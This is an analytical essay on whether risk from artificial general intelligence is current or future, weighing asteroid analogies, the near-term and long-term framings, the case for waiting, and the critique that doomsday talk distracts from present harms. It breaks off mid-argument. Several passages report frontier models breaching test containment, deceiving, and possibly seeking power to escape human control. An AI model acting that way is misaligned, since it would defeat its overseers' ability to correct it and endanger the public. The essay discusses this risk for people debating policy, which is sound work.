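# Is the risk from artificial general intelligence a current concern or a future one that calls for preparation now?

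## What it means to call the risk current or future

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Definitions vary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI only as AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, similar to humans, and uses "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond human cognition. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 article, and researchers have since applied it to asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as well as to AI.

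The usual worry about AGI is that people will lose control of it. Engineers find it hard to state exactly what they want a machine to do. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because being switched off or reprogrammed would keep it from reaching that goal. If the machine were also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, those people would probably fail. Someone could also cause a catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, for instance to design a pathogen, and this would not require AGI.

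Whether these arguments succeed is a separate question from when the danger begins and when anyone should act on it. People often disagree about the timing before they get to the arguments. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how fast AI is improving, but much of it arises because people use the words "risk" and "current" to mean different things.

### Harm and risk

A risk is the chance, at a given time, that a harm, meaning actual damage, will happen later. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) makes much the same distinction for regulators, using "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential dangers.

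A risk can therefore exist today even if any harm would come forty years from now. It can also vanish without causing harm. In December 2004 astronomers thought that the asteroid Apophis might hit Earth in 2029 or 2036. They had ruled out the first date by 2006 and the second by 2013, according to *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*, by the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies coordinate plans against asteroids. Better observations removed the risk without any change in the asteroid's path. The risk depended on what astronomers knew at the time, and the fact that nothing had yet hit anybody would have been a poor objection in 2004 to calling it current.

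Ordinary speech blurs different meanings of "risk". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical ones, among them an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value (roughly, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss). Someone who says that the risk from AGI lies in the future is right if she means the event, which has not happened, but wrong if she means its probability, unless that probability is zero today. Two people can therefore disagree about her statement while agreeing on all the facts.

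### Five senses of "current"

Fixing the meaning of "risk" still leaves "current". Someone who calls the risk from AGI current may mean any of these:

1. The harm is happening.
2. A system able to cause the harm exists.
3. The process leading to such a system is under way.
4. The harm may fall within the period for which people plan.
5. Action is due now.

The truth of one of these claims does not establish the others. Work on a vaccine can be due years before a virus appears, and a harm can be happening when nobody can do anything more about it. The claim that action is due is advice, while the others describe the world, so it follows from them only with a further premise about what the action costs and how long it takes. A safeguard's lead time is the time from the start of work until the safeguard is in place and effective. If a danger is fifty years off and the safeguard against it has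 a lead time of sixty years, work that starts now will finish ten years too late.

### An asteroid due in fifty years

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined in 2019 that a large asteroid was on course to hit Earth in 2069. He used the case to show that a distant danger can call for immediate work. It also separates the five senses fairly clearly.

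The asteroid harms nobody today, but it already exists. The process that would lead to the harm is also under way, because the asteroid is on an orbit that will end in a collision unless someone deflects it.

Whether the impact is soon enough to plan for depends on who is planning. Fifty years is far beyond the next election but well within the life of a twenty-year-old, who would be seventy when it happened. Space agencies do look that far ahead, and SMPAG has agreed thresholds for doing so.

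Those thresholds depend on the kind of action. Planning for space missions should start when a predicted impact lies within 50 years, has a probability above 1% and involves an object more than 50 metres across. Preparation on the ground should start only when the impact lies within 20 years, has a probability above 10% and involves an object more than 20 metres across. Nobody will launch a mission for an object of 10 to 20 metres. In the imagined case, then, engineers would begin considering missions this year, perhaps one to place a radio transponder with the asteroid and track it more precisely, while the towns under its path could wait another thirty years to make emergency plans. SMPAG's reasons are that several decades of warning allow a mission to study the object before anyone tries to deflect it, and that emergency planners need to know roughly where it will come down.

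Global Challenges Foundation's *Near earth asteroids* describes how the asteroid 2024 YR4 became the first to meet the minimum criteria for a formal notice from the United Nations to all its member states. The probability of an impact prompted the notice, though the asteroid had caused no damage.

### The same questions about AGI

AGI gives a different pattern of answers, and people contest some of them much more than others.

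Nobody disputes that the existential harm has yet to happen, and few dispute that AI does lesser harms today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the scientific evidence for policymakers, finds increasing evidence of these lesser harms. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its summary, gives cyberattacks and misleading information as examples. People disagree only when someone holds that such harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, an idea called accumulative risk. They are then disagreeing about which harm the speaker is counting.

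The evidence favours the view that no existing AI system could cause a catastrophe through loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing evidence of capabilities that would help an AI system undermine human control, and some use of them in certain scenarios, but judges that current capabilities remain insufficient. It defines loss of control as an AI operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The Washington State broadcaster TVW, in *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), mentions reports that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, breached containment during tests and hacked into real companies. Such a breach is evidence that a model can get out of a test environment, but weaker evidence that it could stay out of human control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds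 too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities would scale into a loss-of-control risk.

Whether the risk is current or future may depend on whether it includes making a catastrophe more likely, as well as causing one outright. An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one; the standard example is war between great powers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose that AI is already such a factor because it shifts power among states, companies and citizens and damages the information people rely on. They present this as a hypothesis with plausible causal pathways and do not measure how much risk AI adds. If they are right, AI that can contribute to an existential catastrophe exists now, whether or not anyone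 ever builds AGI.

The parties to this debate agree that a process is under way, at least in the sense that people are trying to build such AI. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, told TVW that the field is aiming at AI "far smarter than all humans". They disagree about where the effort will lead. Russell quotes a report from AI100, a project on the future of AI, which said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that the risks of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. AI development also differs from an asteroid's path in that it depends on people's decisions rather than physics, so nobody can compute its end point from its present course. The Australian summary allows for progress that slows, continues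 at its current rate or accelerates dramatically before 2030.

No one knows the arrival time, the date at which AI first becomes able to cause an existential catastrophe. Forecasters can therefore only give a probability that the harm will fall within a given planning period, and their forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Even if they accepted the same forecast, a minister who plans for four years and a pension fund manager who plans for forty could disagree about whether the danger concerns them.

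The sharpest dispute is over whether action is due now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The economist Robin Hanson took the other side in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He quoted the asteroid passage from Russell's book *Human Compatible* and replied that Russell "has not made a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask".

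The asteroid thresholds suggest that both sides should say which action they mean. Funding research, drafting emergency plans and halting development differ greatly in cost and lead time, and someone could reasonably think that funding research is overdue but halting development is premature. AI has no equivalent of the agreed numbers that trigger each step for asteroids. This is partly because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains difficult to assess how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory safeguards are warranted, or to tell when a model has reached that threshold.

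### Near-term and long-term

Most of the literature divides the subject into "near-term" and "long-term". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces this division to the early history of the field. In the 1960s, researchers such as I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long, and Good warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. The predictions failed, and during the lean period known as the AI winter most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Many came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability.

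Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, helped reopen the debate in the 2010s by leading to useful products and making the grander projections seem less far-fetched. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and warnings from celebrities then drew public attention to the long-term question. A backlash followed, in which Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that this worry distracted people from the discrimination that algorithms were already building into work and policing. Baum calls the two camps "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on the potential for radically transformative AI. He notes that nanotechnology had gone through a similar split.

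The labels are worse than they look. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that they bundle four separate dimensions:

- capabilities: whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI;
- impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further ahead;
- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones;
- extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to the very large ones.

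Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Prunkl and Whittlestone show that even a single author may switch between them. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise (society is grappling with them today) and long-term issues by how advanced the AI has to be.

The bundling is harmful because it hides mixed cases. Algorithms now in use might entrench inequalities for generations, and neither label fits a current capability with a distant impact. LeCun's own worry is another mixed case. He told TVW that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI, because AI will come to mediate everything people read and hear. This fear is about the future but does not depend on machines escaping human control.

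Certainty and extremity, on this account, have less to do with time than with why people choose their work. Researchers who want solid evidence tend to work on problems that are already visible, while those who want to prevent the worst outcomes have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension divides the two communities more than timing does. Their suggestion is persuasive because it explains why better forecasts alone would be unlikely to reconcile the two groups.

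Anyone who keeps the labels needs exact definitions, and *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) gives the most careful ones. It defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or is under active development with a clear path to being built and deployed, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI as anything in between. Baum considers drawing these lines by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact or urgency. He chooses feasibility for the near term and capability for the long term, partly because this matches how people already use the terms.

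As Baum himself points out, neither definition mentions a date, so a "long-term AI risk" is not necessarily a long time away. AGI would count as long-term AI even if a company finished it next year, and when Baum wrote, the earliest survey estimates for human-level AI already fell within what most people would call the near term. Near-term AI can also remain in use for decades. The B-52H bomber entered service in the 1960s and the US military plans to fly it through the 2050s, so an algorithm installed in it today could still be running thirty years from now and would still count as near-term AI.

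### Two exchanges

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that superintelligence was no threat to humanity. He relied on a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, and he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable future. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was imminent, and that an event more than 25 years away can still deserve attention.

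Etzioni addressed whether the harm may fall within the period for which people plan, while Dafoe and Russell addressed whether action is needed now. Both answers could be correct, as they are for an asteroid that will hit after the period a government plans for but can be deflected only if work starts early. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who discuss this exchange, think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem is and how tractable it is today, two questions that a survey about dates doesn't settle.

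The second exchange began in 2015, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he did not worry about advanced AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on the planet, he argued, so nobody could work productively on the problem now. Russell answered in 2019 that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He also thought the comparison was a bad one, because companies and governments are already putting large resources into more capable AI, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He wrote that a closer match would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe on arrival.

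Ng starts from the fact that the dangerous system does not exist, while Russell starts from the process that may lead to one, and each could accept the other's point. But they disagree about whether anyone knows what to prepare for. People planning a move to Mars know beforehand that they will need air, and Ng doubts that anybody knows the equivalent for AGI. Russell believes that he does. He thinks the basic mistake is to build machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot specify the objective completely and correctly. Agreeing on what "now" means would not settle whether early work can find the right target.

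### Why the concern need not rest on the far future

The label "long-term" also encourages the idea that only people who care about distant generations have reason to worry about AGI. That idea has some historical basis, since Baum traces the futurist camp partly to the ethical view that all lives count equally, whenever they are lived. On this view, far more people may live in the future than live now, so anything that could end human history or change its course outweighs almost everything else. This reasoning is the core of what is now called longtermism. The philosopher Toby Ord includes the same emphasis in his definition of existential risk, which refers to the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential".

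But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, which is bad enough without considering future generations. Swoboda and colleagues propose to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, which makes this point easier to see. AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term future?* argues that most people alive today can expect to live to 2060, and that surveys have put the chance of general AI before then above 50%. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

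The argument does not depend on Irving's estimate. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction within their lifetimes means an expected 80 million deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. Someone who gives no weight to the distant future can still find that alarming.

The argument holds only if the catastrophe could come while people now living are still alive. If AGI were three hundred years away, someone who cared only about people alive today would have little reason to think about it. A longtermist would still have a strong reason, and Baum describes futurists as holding that transformative AI matters even if it is centuries off and unlikely. Caring about the far future therefore makes very late or very improbable catastrophes matter more. If a catastrophe has a serious chance of arriving in the next few decades, caring about the far future adds a reason for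 concern but isn't necessary for it.

Caring about the far future does not commit anyone to working on AGI. Someone who cares deeply about people in 2200 might reasonably spend her career on today's algorithms if she thinks their effects on inequality or privacy will be hard to reverse.

### Four positions

Most people who argue about timing hold one of four views, or a mixture of them. The first is that people can deal with the problem when it comes, without much work beforehand. The second is that the harms AI is already doing should take priority. The third is that preparation has to start before the danger exists. The fourth is that the risk is already here, in the systems now in use or in the race to build their successors.

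## The view that the problem can be met when it comes

Someone can believe that AGI will be dangerous one day and still think now is the wrong time to work on the danger. On this view, people will handle AI much as they handled earlier technologies, by fixing problems once they show up. Robin Hanson has argued this for well over a decade.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, begins by supposing that AI will develop as energy and transport did. Many competing suppliers would sell systems of similar ability at similar prices. The systems would improve no faster than customers could find uses for them, and would take over human tasks slowly, one after another. His case for waiting then runs roughly as follows:

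1. Most technologies improve gradually, through many small advances by competing suppliers.
2. People mostly deal with the problems of such technologies as they appear.
3. To control a system, people have usually needed to see in detail how it does its work.
4. Money invested now will pay for far more analysis later than it could buy today.
5. So early work on controlling AI is especially valuable only if AI progress will be unusually lumpy.

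Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. The extreme case is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario, in which a single AI suddenly surpasses every other system and overpowers the world. Nobody could do much once this had begun, and nobody knows when it would begin, so any protective work would have to start now. Hanson accepts this reasoning but thinks the scenario is improbable.

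Hanson gave his evidence in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a jump, but said it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing. The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because citations measure how researchers spread their attention, not how much each idea adds to what machines can do.

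Hanson also doubts that losing control of an AI would be a new kind of problem. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but he compares this to a coup, which owners and governments already know how to guard against. Where bystanders might get hurt, he would rely on liability insurance, as people do with cars. Insurance is the weakest part of the case, because it requires survivors to compensate and a solvent insurer to pay them, so it could not cover human extinction.

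In the interview, he expected AI to make up a large part of the world when it arrives and to deserve a fair amount of effort then. But he compared building a research field now to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He also feared that years of early alarm would teach the public to dismiss the concern before it became acute. In his 2022 post, he accepts small groups working on unlikely scenarios, with budgets in proportion to the odds. He objects that so many people who take the long-term future seriously treat an AI takeover as the default.

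Hanson restated his position, largely unchanged, after ChatGPT appeared. He added that the next great economic transition would probably last about a decade, and he thought that was long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to expose the problem. He considered chatbots especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people fear.

### AI as a normal technology

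The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion through a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that it is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

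Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products from them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

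Narayanan and Kapoor's version assumes less than Hanson's, because it allows that AI methods may improve suddenly. They expect the gradual part to come afterwards, as organisations decide what to entrust to a system. In their view, a robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They recognise that a system might behave well in tests and turn harmful once it had power, and that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat this as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect deception as well as making it possible.

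They nevertheless want governments to do a good deal now. Their general policy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It includes:

- funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts into government;
- requiring developers to be transparent and to report harmful incidents;
- protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems.

They consider these measures useful however AI develops. They also cautiously favour competition and the open release of models, though they admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They reject licences to build powerful AI and other attempts to restrict it to a few organisations, because such rules would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

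Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), argues more strongly for acting now. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their account of slow economic change but not their calm about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their views on the economy and on safety rest on different arguments. Slow adoption protects jobs for a while, but an attacker can use AI to hack a hospital without waiting for companies to reorganise. They also estimate that the models anyone can obtain trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restricting access would gain little time. They want governments to use that time on defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing the security of schools and power grids. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan had judged preparation for catastrophic risks to be "on track", but by 2026 he and Kapoor were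 calling the American government's work on resilience underwhelming.

The point about attackers also weakens the reassurance about loss of control. An AI that had escaped its developer would not need companies to adopt it either, and a developer can run its newest system before any customer has tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that stronger defences also work against a runaway AI. That is reasonable if, as they predict, AI never becomes much more capable than people using AI. As tests, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is harder to refute than it sounds. They discount experiments in which people give up a small sum to charity, because people often donate anyway, so even an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would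 not clearly refute it.

### Safety work without a design

Some AI researchers agree with Hanson that control depends on seeing the details. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, said in 2015 that proposing specific safeguards against AGI was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He had no objection to raising awareness or exploring the possibilities. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a highly critical survey of such views, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that AI is already in use, so innovation and safety can proceed together. Their reply has become stronger as researchers have gained more capable systems to experiment on.

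The case for preparing now would be weaker if Yann LeCun were right about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he does not regard them as a viable path to human-level intelligence. If so, AGI will need a design that nobody has yet made to work, and safeguards built closely around language models may not transfer to it. That is a reason to postpone some technical work, but it has no obvious bearing on whether a government should hire experts or plan for emergencies. LeCun also believes that fears of a takeover are overblown, but he could be wrong about that even if he is right about language models.

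Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars rests on a similar doubt, and he preferred to work on immediate, better-defined problems. In his reply, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reproduce, Russell also explains why the comparison is so persuasive. It implies that the risk is far off. It also implies two things that are not about timing: that people could manage the risk easily, and that they are very unlikely even to attempt what would create it.

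### Too early and too unlikely

Someone who thinks it is too early to act on the danger from AGI accepts that the danger may be real but expects effort to achieve more later, whereas someone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to act on doesn't consider the effort worthwhile now or later, unless the evidence changes. Forecasts that AGI will arrive sooner would count against the claim that it is too early, but they would not be evidence that AGI, once built, would turn against people.

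Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes only the likelihood of an AI takeover, and his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives. People who fear a takeover often argue that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not show this. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.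 This is fairly weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer to a question and still act differently.

Hanson conflates the claim that preparation can wait with the claim that little special preparation is needed at all. He asks in his title why people should not wait, but if an AI coup is no more worrying than a human one, there is little reason for a special effort against AI coups at any time.

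Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements ruled out an impact. They contrast both with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. The comparison is a good argument against drastic measures, but it also supports studying the risk now, since astronomers had to keep observing the asteroid to learn that it would miss.

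Anyone who says it is too early should be able to say what would show that the time had come. Hanson partly does so. In 2019 he wanted researchers to track the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of AI progress. He also said he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural feature.

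### Which premise carries the weight

Hanson presents lumpiness as the deciding question. But after interviewing him, Bergal (2019) wrote in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that she suspected much of his disagreement with people worried about AI came from his longer forecast. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several, while AI researchers tended to say about fifty years.

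Hanson's own arithmetic supports her. If human-level AI is on average 200 years away and will come in one unpredictable jump, the chance that it comes next year is about 1 in 200, which he agreed would be high enough to justify doing something. If it will come through many small steps instead, it will arrive close to the average date, perhaps 10% sooner or later, and the chance for next year is almost zero. But if the average is ten years, the same reasoning puts its arrival between nine and eleven years from now. Gradual progress makes the date more predictable, which is reassuring only to someone who already has reason to think the date is distant.

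The financial argument also depends on how far off artificial general intelligence is. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation will grow more than elevenfold in fifty years but by only 28% in five. The extra money also can't always make up for lost time, because some research has to be done one step after another.

Gradual progress does not by itself give people enough time to respond, either. Suppose a problem first becomes visible in systems that are, by some measure, one-eighth as capable as the dangerous ones, so that capability must double three times before the danger arrives. People would have fifteen years to respond if capability doubled every five years, but only one year if it doubled every four months, though progress would be equally smooth in both cases. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* adds that people have repeatedly underestimated AI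 because they are bad at judging exponential growth, so they may also waste some of the time they have.

This helps explain why some people reject foom and still worry. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* objected that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears AI coups without expecting lumpy progress, and that Hanson should say which of Christiano's premises he rejects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor. Its author grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

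### Progress since 2022

AI progress since Hanson's post has been fairly gradual by his standard. No company has left all its rivals far behind, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, openly available models follow the leading ones within months. They also report that American economic growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, as one would expect if AI were an ordinary general-purpose technology.

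Progress has also been fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected a fault that had modestly inflated some recent figures, and by May 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, considers recent advances an inflection point that has dramatically changed the timeline for major risks, though he also describes persistent limitations. Software tasks are easier to score than most work, so these figures do not give a date for AGI, but they make it harder to justify waiting on the grounds that AGI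 is a century or more away.

Hanson's assumption that abilities would not grow faster than customers could usefully apply them has held up less well than his prediction of gradual progress. If the assumption were right, customers would discover each problem through ordinary use before the next advance. But Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption implies that abilities do grow faster than people put them to use. A dangerous ability could then exist in a laboratory for some time before customers could discover the problem.

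## The view that harms already happening should come first

Waiting for customers to discover problems works only if somebody then fixes them. People who put present harms first argue that the public has already discovered many problems with AI, including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and traumatised workers, and that companies and governments have done too little about them. They object when attention goes instead to a machine that might one day kill everyone.

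Kate Crawford made this objection in 2016. It became much more prominent in the spring of 2023, when well-known scientists and executives issued a series of warnings about AI.

### The warnings of 2023 and the replies

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by its founder, Timnit Gebru, with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as its call for watermarks on synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms companies were already causing. They also called longtermism, which they saw behind the letter, a "dangerous ideology".

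In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, announced that he was leaving Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of large language models and AGI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that AI's risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. Its signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a "global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others.

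In June the editors of *Nature* responded with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors made two main complaints. The first was that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which benefits technology companies and makes a catastrophic war more likely. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to regulate.

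Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make the case at greater length in *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They begin with a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, thinks the earth is ending and starts a stampede. Their conclusion is milder than the story suggests, since they want a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside present harms, the benefits of AI, and other threats such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

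### The harms they have in mind

Discrimination is the current harm that comes up most often. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which medical researchers found that GPT-4 changed its diagnoses and treatment recommendations according to a patient's race or gender. They also describe people who suffer because AI developers have no data about them. In 2018 the World Economic Forum reported that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lacked internet access, generated none. A system trained on such data will reflect the needs of the American household much better than those of the Mozambican one.

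The complaints about labour concern both workers who help make AI and workers whose jobs are affected by it. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, describe contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not reproduce it. They add that some employers lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output, and that management software makes wage theft easier. Gebru and her co-authors object to companies using artists' work without payment.

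Critics cite wrongful arrests and the "digital border walls" that immigrants face as examples of surveillance. Their worries about misinformation include deepfakes in elections. Jecker and colleagues also describe a smaller and better documented case, in which an American federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 in 2023 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Certain harms and an uncertain catastrophe

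People who take this position tend to make three claims together:

- present harms deserve priority because they are certain;
- attention to extinction crowds them out;
- talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI.

These claims need separate evidence. A company might profit from talk of extinction without anyone neglecting discrimination as a result, and discrimination might deserve priority even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

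The argument from certainty is strongest as a point about urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the day after the Statement, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It points out that the Covid pandemic was still going on, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and dangerous climate change had very probably begun. It also argues that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

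But ranking two problems requires considering their size as well as their certainty. Even a 1% chance of extinction means tens of millions of expected deaths. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, answer that multiplying probability by harm in this way resembles Pascal's wager, in which a terrible enough outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Most people do not set priorities that way, they say, and governments spend little on deflecting asteroids although a large one could end civilisation. Their reply is fair if extinction from AI is extremely improbable, as they believe, but the comparison with Pascal fails if the probability is a few per cent, because people routinely insure against less likely dangers. The dispute is therefore about the probability of extinction, which the certainty of present harms doesn't settle.

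In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He argued that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss the risk from AI so confidently, and recommended that researchers work on near and distant risks together.

Some critics are confident that extinction is improbable because they have a low opinion of the technology. Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that language models have no ability to reason and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. Their view is hard to reconcile with models that now complete software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. Jecker and colleagues quote Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković as conceding that AI was not an "imminent" catastrophic risk, but the quote is from a book published in 2008.

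A better argument for priority concerns fairness. Jecker observes in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a loan or parole. She notes in her paper that a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America. If this is right, there is a reason to put present harms first that does not depend on counting deaths, because the people who suffer them have a claim against those who cause them. But extinction would kill the same people, so fairness does not make preventing it less important.

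Jecker and colleagues also aim much of their criticism at longtermism. They point out that the philosopher William MacAskill accepts that longtermism would move resources away from today's global poor. That objection does not apply to people who fear that AI will kill people alive today.

### The distraction argument

The claim that attention to extinction crowds out present harms is usually called the distraction argument. Its defenders have mostly made it in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it as follows:

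1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies frame the debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to concentrate legislation on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms AI does today.
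3. So it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

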